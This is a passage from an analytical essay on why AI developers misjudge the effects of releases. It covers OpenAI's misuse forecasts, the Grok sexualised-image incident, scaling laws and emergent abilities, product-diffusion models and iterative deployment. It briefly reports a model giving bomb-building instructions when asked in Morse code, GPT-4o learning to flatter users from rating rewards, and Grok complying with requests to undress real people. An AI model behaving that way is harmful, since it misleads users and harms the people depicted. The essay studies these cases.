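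OpenAI distinguished misuse it had not anticipated from misuse it had anticipated but expected to be less common. The spam seems to belong to the second group, because automated spam was on the list from 2019. OpenAI had ranked this harm too low, which matters because a company builds its defences against the harms it ranks highest. OpenAI also admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

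The incident database suggests a similar correction. By Rao and colleagues' count, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of incidents, about twice the share for disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence.

OpenAI also based one of its precautions on a poor prediction. It expected long texts to be the main danger, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so it limited how much GPT-3 could write at a time. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

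The account does not break down the hundreds of cases, although OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics. Influence operations may have been rare on the service, or common but well hidden. A filter can easily spot a racist fantasy, while a paragraph of propaganda may look like any other political opinion. Still, OpenAI's admission that it had not prepared for the right things seems credible, because the company had good reason to claim that it had.

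### Sexualised images made with Grok

In both OpenAI cases the company made the prediction. With Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, outsiders made it.

#### The warning

xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates images and short videos, on 4 August 2025. A "Spicy" setting allowed nudity. The next day a journalist for The Verge reported that the tool had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked to undress her.

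On 14 August, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked US law enforcement agencies to investigate xAI's Grok Imagine. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), tests three days earlier had shown that the Spicy setting did not yet work on real photos uploaded by users. The groups wrote that xAI could remove this limit at any time, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Their warning was more precise than most because they named the product, the harm and the change that would cause it, though they gave no probability or date.

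#### What happened

Around New Year, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began replying to photos of people with requests that Grok undress them. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counted 102 attempts to put someone in a bikini during ten minutes on 2 January. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. When a musician in Rio de Janeiro protested on X about pictures of herself, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. Reuters also found several sexualised images of children.

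The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days, in 41 percent of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and estimated just over three million, or 65 percent. Both estimates imply roughly 4.5 million posts in total, so they differ mainly in which images they count. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

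The groups had written about the Spicy setting for videos, whereas X's users produced the torrent by typing instructions to the chatbot in public replies. A strict reader might count that small difference against the forecast, but the groups correctly predicted the harm, the product and the use of real photos.

After the images spread, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the 15 groups, told Reuters that the groups had warned of a "nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Their original request does describe the product as essentially a "nudify" app.

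#### Whether xAI foresaw it

Three experts told Reuters that child-safety campaigners and other groups had warned xAI and that the company took no notice. The groups addressed their August request to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, so it doesn't show that anyone who made decisions at xAI read it. The testers' complaints before the GPT-4o update raise the same doubt, because they may not have reached the right people in a usable form.

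The product itself is better evidence of what xAI predicted. In August, xAI offered the Spicy setting for generated images but not for uploaded photos. The company may not have finished the feature for photos, but more likely somebody there saw the danger of undressing real people. Apps that undress people in photos had also existed for years, mostly on obscure websites and the messaging service Telegram. Grok made this effortless and free, and a developer could easily have predicted that some people would use it that way.

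The first days of January are easier to judge because the images were now public and users were complaining about them on xAI's own network. On 2 January Musk replied to edited bikini pictures with laughing emojis. xAI had answered an earlier inquiry from Reuters about images of children with the words "Legacy Media Lies". X introduced limits on editing people's pictures, and by 15 January Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was calling them a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Even if xAI had not foreseen the earlier harm, it failed to act on the harm that occurred between the first complaints and those limits.

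#### How regulators responded

French ministers reported X to prosecutors on 2 January, and India's IT ministry wrote to the company. By 6 January officials in the European Union, Malaysia and Brazil had also condemned the images or called for investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

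Thirty-five US state attorneys general wrote to xAI. According to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, they blamed the company's product choices, including the Spicy setting, and its marketing, but acknowledged its recent countermeasures. The 15 groups had sent their request to state attorneys general the previous August, so any failure to act on that warning was not xAI's alone.

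The formal investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet on whether X broke the law. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed an age-check problem that had little to do with Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* says British law limits what the regulator can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce the ones it had.

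Ofcom's case could help settle what X expected, because X's 2025 risk assessment would be a dated record from before the outcome. The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and, separately, to take proportionate measures against it. If the assessment leaves out sexualised edits of real people, X either failed to foresee them or chose not to record them. If it includes them and X took no precautions, X foresaw the harm and failed to act.

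Regulators can also find both failures in one company. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out a provisional case over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through its first four annual risk assessments. But the Commission also concluded that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the harm was, or studied particular tactics, such as AI-made content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest these findings. If they hold up, the company knew about scams in general but had not tried to learn the details it needed to stop them, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it foresaw the harm.

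### Warnings that did not come true

The Grok warning is impressive partly because it came true. Advocacy groups issue many warnings, and a group that objected to every new image generator would eventually be right. Judging how well anyone predicts harm therefore requires counting failed predictions too, and it is often unclear what counts as a failed prediction.

If a predicted harm is not recorded, the warning may have been a false alarm, a precaution may have prevented the harm, the harm may not have happened yet, or it may have happened and gone unrecorded. GPT-2 offers some evidence on each possibility.

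| Explanation | What would support it | What happened with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No harm even where nobody took the precaution | Others released similar or larger models in 2019, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse that November |
| Successful precaution | Blocked attempts, or harm where the precaution was missing | Some talk of misuse on forums, but no sign of working tools |
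| Delay | Harm that arrives with better models or easier tools | OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 by March 2022 |
| Unrecorded harm | Better monitoring that finds cases others missed | Nobody could rule out misuse by states |

Cases where somebody skipped the precaution are the most informative. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. If OpenAI's caution had been the main thing preventing misuse, we would expect some misuse of these other models.

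But OpenAI's caution also influenced other developers. Several adopted staged releases, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy of OpenAI's model decided against it after discussions with researchers. The comparison between OpenAI and less cautious developers is therefore less clear than it first seems, and it covers only a few months.

Blocked attempts are a second kind of evidence. A developer that runs a model as a service can count refused requests and closed accounts, and a high count suggests that people did want to cause the harm. OpenAI had this evidence for GPT-3, but not for a model that people downloaded. An absence of attempts is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody was interested or that a visible safeguard deterred people.

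A developer can also relax a precaution for some users and see what changes. OpenAI's pilot study of longer outputs did roughly this, and suggested that the length limit was achieving little. The method suits harms that are mild and reversible, but it would be irresponsible to use it to test whether safeguards against biological weapons are necessary.

Delay is the most awkward explanation, because it can be used to defend any warning. Someone who predicts a flood of machine-written propaganda can always say it is still coming, unless the prediction includes a condition or a deadline. In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely if generated text became more reliable and coherent. GPT-3's text was better, and spam, one of the four misuses on the original list, appeared on the service. The warning about GPT-2 therefore looks more premature than false, at least for spam.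 There is too little evidence to say the same about influence operations, which had worried the company most.

A warning can also be reasonable even if the harm never occurs, because a harm with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. But a reasonable warning doesn't always justify delaying a release. Waiting is worthwhile if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the damage that waiting would avoid, exceeds what users and researchers lose in the meantime. OpenAI didn't publish estimates of these quantities in 2019.

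OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the decision to withhold GPT-2 as part of a strategy of treating AI systems with "outsized caution" relative to their apparent power. OpenAI thought this approach made sense if highly capable AI was going to arrive in one sudden jump and developers needed practice. It now expects gradual progress and prefers to learn from each release. This explanation fits the uncertainty OpenAI expressed in 2019, but it makes the company's overestimate of the threat look more like deliberate caution than the documents from that year do. In those, OpenAI said it was worried that people would misuse this particular model, and later conceded that part of the threat was less immediate than it had thought.

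## Theories of why effects are hard to foresee

OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 and underestimated the appeal of ChatGPT. A useful theory of such errors would let us predict which effects developers will misjudge, and in which direction. Some theories concern the models, and others the market or the companies. Several could be true at once.

### Smooth averages, surprising details

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that large models are predictable on average and unpredictable in detail. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. As developers add data and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Lourie, Cho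 and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in simpler letters is:

Loss = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers find E and the other values by training small models. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it.

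But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a sum, and a larger model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0. The model has learned arithmetic, yet its average loss has fallen by only 0.00005. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

Their examples include three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, when guessing would score about 25 percent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent.

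Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the fantasy game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which in effect gave them access to the whole model.

The researchers wanted to show how a harmful ability could appear unnoticed, so they asked language models to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task they think no such model should perform. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

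If this theory is right, developers should forecast a model's general quality well and its particular uses and faults badly. However, some faults also change smoothly with model size. In the same study, the toxicity of the models' text rose steadily with their size, so a developer who had measured it in small models could have predicted the problem in larger ones. Some effects may therefore seem unpredictable only because nobody measured them.

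### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), reply that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If the model has probability r of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it has probability r^5 of earning the point.

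| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A researcher who looks only at the middle column sees almost no progress and then a sudden leap, although the last column shows the same models improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. With a larger set of test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives either full credit or none for a multiple-choice answer.

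Later work supports part of each position. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The groups remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone did not create them. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, even though the most common result jumped.

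This suggests that a forecaster should estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability, instead of looking for the size at which the ability appears. But the evidence comes from small models and partly retrained ones with at most 1.5 billion parameters. No company can afford to train its best model hundreds of times to find out whether its abilities depended on chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites another result against the scoring explanation. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, whichever measure they used.

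Sudden jumps are only one kind of irregularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 percent). On others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, or showed no trend. On one common-sense test, performance followed an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another, although both studies used models trained on the same text collection.

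*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the closest wrong answer 35 percent, while a larger model gives them 42 and 45 percent. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model does. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

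Better methods make models' scores easier to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard formula. Working with small models, Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Some of the irregularity that researchers report may therefore come from running too few experiments.

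The dispute over sudden abilities matters less for releases than for planning a model. A sudden ability can surprise a company that is still planning, but by release the model is finished and its developer can test it. ChatGPT's benchmark scores were similar to those of models already on sale.

The endless variety of inputs better explains surprises after release. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more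 reliable models.

If a developer can draw a realistic sample of inputs, it doesn't need to try every possible one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations predicted misbehaviour much better than existing tests did. Sampling works best for common requests and worst for strange ones, such as those written in Morse code.

### Why early users don't reveal the size of a market

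Even a developer that understood its model perfectly would have to predict how many people will use it. The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, is a standard account of how new products spread. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many versions. The basic equation is:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and M is the number who eventually will. Each remaining person may adopt independently, at a rate p, or by imitating others, at a rate that grows with the share who already have the product. The parameter q measures the strength of imitation. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as people copy each other, and slows again as fewer people are left to adopt.

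Multiplying out the brackets shows why early figures are so uninformative:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M

At first N is tiny compared with M, so the last term hardly matters and growth depends on pM and q − p, which is close to q when p is small. A small market of eager people can have the same pM as a huge market of reluctant ones. In this example, both markets have a pM of 30,000 and a q of 0.4.

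| Periods since launch | Users if M = 1 million and p = 0.03 | Users if M = 100 million and p = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 87,000 | 92,000 |
| 5 | 346,000 | 477,000 |
| 10 | 835,000 | 3.9 million |
| 20 | 997,000 | 69 million |

The two products differ by about 6 percent after two periods, but after twenty, one has 69 times as many users as the other. New adoption peaks after about 6 periods in the small market and 18 in the large one.

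A developer that knew q exactly could learn something from the 6 percent gap, but nobody knows q at launch. If q were 0.45 in the small market, the product would have about 37,000 users after one period and 91,500 after two, almost the same as in the large market. One popular news story could have a bigger effect than that.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that when the timing of each adoption is partly random, no unbiased method can estimate M reliably until enough people have adopted. If adoption followed the equation exactly, any short stretch of data would be enough to calculate M. For a product that spreads almost entirely by imitation, a reliable estimate isn't possible until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. The wait is shorter if many people adopt independently.

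The researchers tested their theory on records of product reviews and, because epidemics follow a closely related equation, on records of doctor's visits for flu-like illness. Two-thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half of their forecasts of the peak's height were still wrong by more than 50 percent. When they supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90 percent of forecasts were within 50 percent. The rate of spread was easy to learn, but the forecasts had lacked the size of the population.

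That suggests getting round the limit by estimating M from other data. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated it from regions where infections had already peaked, and their early forecasts improved substantially. A developer could do the same with comparable products, if it can find any.

Other kinds of data also improve forecasts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to the early spread of solar panels and found that its forecasts for later quarters were off by 47 percent on average. A model of how people decide whether and when to buy was off by 16 percent.

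The Bass model helps explain why Turley and Altman expected interest in ChatGPT to fade while it was still spreading, and why Sora's future was hard to predict from its early popularity. The model predicts errors in both directions, because the same early figures could come from a fad or a mass product. But it does not explain the bets that OpenAI's staff made before launch, when they had no user figures.

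The basic equation also fits AI products poorly. It assumes that nobody stops using the product and that M never changes, but people cancel subscriptions and new models attract new kinds of users. Langrené and colleagues describe versions that allow for people who quit and for successive generations of a product, but these would require a developer to estimate more values from the same few weeks of data.

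### Familiarity and new interfaces

Several OpenAI insiders said they had low expectations of ChatGPT because they were used to GPT-4. This explanation assumes that people judge a product against what they already have. Suppose the public's existing tools can handle 10 percent of the tasks people want help with, a new chatbot can handle 40 percent, and an unreleased model that staff already use can handle 70 percent. The chatbot would then seem 30 points better to the public than what they had, but 30 points worse to the staff.

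If this explanation is right, developers should underestimate demand most when their unreleased models are far ahead of what the public can use. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have more capable systems internally than they offer to the public, so the conditions for this error still exist. But the evidence for the explanation is mainly what people remembered after ChatGPT succeeded, and it cannot account for launches that disappointed, such as Sora. Familiarity can also improve a forecast. Anthropic's engineers knew Claude Code well, and their enthusiasm correctly indicated that other programmers would want it.

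A researcher could test whether familiarity with a better model lowers employees' forecasts of demand for a product. Two groups of employees would predict demand, but only one would use the better model first. Comparing employees with the public would not isolate this effect, because they differ in many other ways.

A related theory is that developers focus on what a model can do and neglect how easily people can use it. People try a tool if they expect the result to be worth the effort. When the effort falls from an afternoon of programming to typing a sentence, as it did with ChatGPT, millions of small tasks become worth trying, even though the model has not improved.

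The same applies to misuse, as the edited photos from Grok showed. Safety reviewers who check only whether a new model can do something older tools cannot would miss the harm caused by making an existing capability free and effortless.

One theory is that the biggest surprises follow changes in price, access and convenience, even when the model stays the same. But many new interfaces, apparently including OpenAI's plugins, have little effect. Unless a developer measures convenience before launch, for instance by watching strangers try to use the product, it can credit the interface for any success and forget the interfaces that failed.

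### Rivalry and the rewards for forecasting

Companies may also forecast badly because they have little incentive to forecast well. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make investment in large models less risky, since a company can estimate the overall performance that a given amount of computing will produce. Impressive models also bring companies prestige and help them recruit researchers. Developers therefore have strong reasons to build and release models even when they cannot predict the models' particular effects.

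Competition gives developers less time to study a release's likely effects, as it did before ChatGPT's launch. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and that any harm often falls on other people.

Suppose delaying a release by a month for more testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales. Suppose also that the testing has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $100 million. The expected benefit of waiting is then $100 million for society as a whole but only $10 million for the company, so a company that considers only its own costs will release the model at once.

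Accurate forecasters may also get little credit inside a company. If an employee predicts a harm and the company prevents it, there is no visible result. If the company releases the product anyway, the written prediction may become evidence against the company, as X's risk assessment could in Britain.

This theory predicts that companies will be good at forecasting what affects their own income and bad at forecasting harm to others. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic's revenue projection for the second quarter of 2026 was off by only 6 percent, while OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. But Anthropic also made an expensive mistake by underestimating its growth over the whole year. Weak incentives cannot be the main reason for that error, because Anthropic had a strong financial reason to forecast correctly.

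### Unwilling to look, or unable to see?

These theories lead to disagreement about policy. Better rules and incentives would help if developers are mostly unwilling to look for effects, but if the effects are unpredictable in principle, the rules should concentrate on limiting and repairing damage.

Song and colleagues provide evidence of neglect, writing that structured methods for studying possible accidents, long used by engineers in nuclear power and aviation, are not yet widely used to assess the risks of AI. In probabilistic risk assessment, for example, engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup once in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 100,000 uses. Another method, Delphi, collects and combines experts' judgements over several rounds of questions.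 Song and colleagues add that some AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, do map out how people might misuse their models.

Critics argue that these methods suit machines with a known purpose and known parts, such as a pump, whose possible failures an engineer can list. Nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot anticipate every kind of failure by testing before release.

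One way to judge between the two views is to see whether more effort produces better forecasts. Work on scaling laws and simulated conversations shows that it does for model behaviour. For the eventual number of users, studying the first weeks of data more closely soon stops helping, and a developer needs information from other products instead.

For harms, the record suggests that neglect plays a larger role than the second view implies. Outsiders with no access to xAI's systems foresaw the Grok problem, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. But these are cases where someone turned out to be right, so they don't show that harms are generally foreseeable.

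### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it has become part of daily life and is expensive to change.

GPT-4o illustrates both halves. OpenAI easily withdrew the sycophantic update in April, before many people had grown used to it. By August, when OpenAI tried to withdraw the whole model, it knew far more about the effects on vulnerable users, but subscribers protested and it had to bring the model back.

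Bengio and colleagues point out that many applications run on a small number of models, so one fault can spread to all of them, and repairing it after release disrupts people's work. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. This differs slightly from Collingridge's problem because it adds the possibility that the early remedy is a mistake.

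The dilemma is less severe when some effects are foreseeable or when developers make their products easy to change. Collingridge favoured technologies that people could easily correct later. A model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to correct than one that people download. The developer can also tell customers from the start how long a model will be available, and give notice before removing it. These measures make a wrong forecast less harmful, though they don't improve the forecasts themselves.

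### Releasing in steps in order to learn

OpenAI responds to the uncertainty with iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from each. The case for this approach depends on progress being gradual, which OpenAI now expects. If each system resembles the next, the company can use problems with the current model to prepare for its successor, and society has time to adapt.

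OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave limited internal access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, and that the model then failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company says this reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

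This is good evidence that use reveals things tests miss. But the company learned this without releasing the model to the public, so the case supports starting with a small group more than it supports releasing early.

The argument also assumes that each step is small. A developer can choose how much more capable to make its next model but has less control over how many people will use it, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. A company can keep the audience small only by limiting access, which means turning away customers when demand is highest. If the researchers who believe that abilities can appear suddenly are right, even a slightly larger model could occasionally differ from the last one in an important way.

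Another assumption, that failures will be visible, did not hold for GPT-4o's most dangerous conversations. A company that learns mainly from complaints will correct faults that annoy people sooner than faults that people like.

Releases can also change the models themselves. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies what happens when developers train each new model on the outputs of earlier ones that users chose to keep. Users' choices then act as a hidden reward that nobody designed and that may work against the model's safety training. OpenAI did this more directly when it used thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training, and the model learned to flatter users.

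Outsiders, including criminals, also learn from a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing a new model publicly with giving it first to defenders, such as security teams, while attackers stay one generation behind. In this analysis, the benefit of early access depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, not on its overall capability. Developers can therefore release a slightly better model to everyone at once, but a much better one may justify giving defenders a head start. One case the paper examines is Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which the company did limit to selected partners. The estimates came from a panel of language models, so the paper's reasoning deserves more confidence than its numbers.

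Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to the company's contrast between iterative deployment and its earlier caution. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with the current approach, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it had learned at each one. The history supports him on this point, because OpenAI's caution gave it time to learn between versions. With ChatGPT, OpenAI released the product first and had to do much of its learning while millions of people were already using it.

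## Experiments and base rates on which products succeed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT only once, so we can't tell from the outcome whether it was almost certain to succeed or mostly lucky. To tell the difference, researchers would have to release the same product to several similar groups of people, keep the groups apart and see how much the outcomes varied. Three sociologists did this with songs, and a later team estimated the role of luck in how posts spread on Twitter. Developers can also use base rates, since several large software companies have disclosed how often their ideas for improving a product worked.

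### The Music Lab experiment

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could rate each song they heard from one to five stars and then download it.

The site assigned visitors at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds". Each world's download counts started at zero, and only visitors in that world could see them. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, the experiment in effect ran the same market eight times.

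Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order. The second time, visitors in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

A song's quality was defined as how much these people liked it when nobody influenced them, measured by its downloads in the independent condition. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than popular songs did in the independent condition, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. Listing the songs in a ranked column widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs.

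Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. To measure this, the researchers averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2 percent of downloads in one world, 4 percent in another and 9 percent in a third would score 4.7 points, the average of 2, 5 and 7. Scores were higher in the eight worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and higher still when the column was ranked.

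Quality only loosely limited a song's success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share, because a top song could do fairly well or dominate the market.

A simple model shows how small accidents can have such large effects. Suppose visitors choose between two equally good songs, and the chance of choosing each is proportional to its downloads so far plus one. The first visitor is equally likely to pick either song, but if that visitor picks song A, the second will pick A with probability 2/3. After thousands of visitors, A's share of the downloads settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. There is therefore a 40 percent chance that one song ends up with more than 80 percent of the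 downloads. If the visitors ignored one another, each song would get between 49 and 51 percent of 10,000 downloads about 95 percent of the time. Music Lab's visitors were less influenced by download counts than the visitors in this model, because the quality of the songs did affect their success.

Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to pick hits because people in a market influence one another, so success doesn't simply reflect the tastes they already had. If so, better market research would help only up to a point. They also observe that visitors within any one world seem to agree about which songs are good. This makes success look predictable afterwards, which produces hindsight bias even without faulty memory.

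*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not become real for the market as a whole. A company may therefore attract some users simply by advertising its user numbers.

### How far anyone can predict what spreads

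A forecast can miss because the forecaster knew too little or because the outcome depended on luck. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two by predicting how many times people would share, or retweet, a post on Twitter. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for:

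R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

Someone who always predicts the average scores 0, and someone who predicts every outcome exactly scores 1. If luck plays a part, the highest achievable score is less than 1, even for a forecaster who knows everything that can be known beforehand.

The researchers collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained statistical models on the first three weeks and used them to predict the last week. They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million people, which let them start the same post from the same person 1,000 times and see how much the results varied. The table's last column converts each score into the reduction in the typical (root-mean-square) error compared with always predicting the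 average.

| Basis of the prediction | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the post, including how well the same link did before | Under 0.05 | Under 3% |
| Basic facts about the person posting, such as number of followers | Nearly 0.2 | 11% |
| That person's past success as well, all posts | 0.42 | 24% |
| The same, for posts with complete data | 0.48 | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge in a simulation, with posts of varying quality | 0.60 | 37% |
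| Perfect knowledge in a simulation, with posts of equal quality | 0.93 | 74% |

The real predictions explained less than half of the variation, and nearly all of that came from how many retweets the person's earlier posts had received. Adding the subject of the post, or how well it matched the person's usual subjects, made almost no difference.

In the simulations, "quality" means how readily a post spreads. When quality varied by only 15 percent between posts, the highest possible score fell from 0.93 to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each post's quality exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because some posts then spread much further, and the sizes of large cascades vary the most. Imperfect knowledge of quality lowers the score further. In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate of quality rose from 20 to 30 percent.

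Martin and colleagues conclude that predictions can't realistically get much better than theirs. The Twitter data alone can't establish this, because somebody might build a better model, and the simulations leave out much of how people share things. But both support the conclusion. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) reports similar figures from a different simulation, in which facts known in advance explained between 32 and 46 percent of the variation in cascade size, depending on the shape of the network.

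Predictions can be well calibrated and still explain little of the variation between individual cases. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter whose model explained only about a third of the variation between posts, although its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Such a model might correctly predict that posts of a certain kind get three retweets on average, even though most get none and a few get thousands. A company with a hundred small features can use averages like these to plan its total server capacity, but they are much less useful to a company about to make a single large launch.

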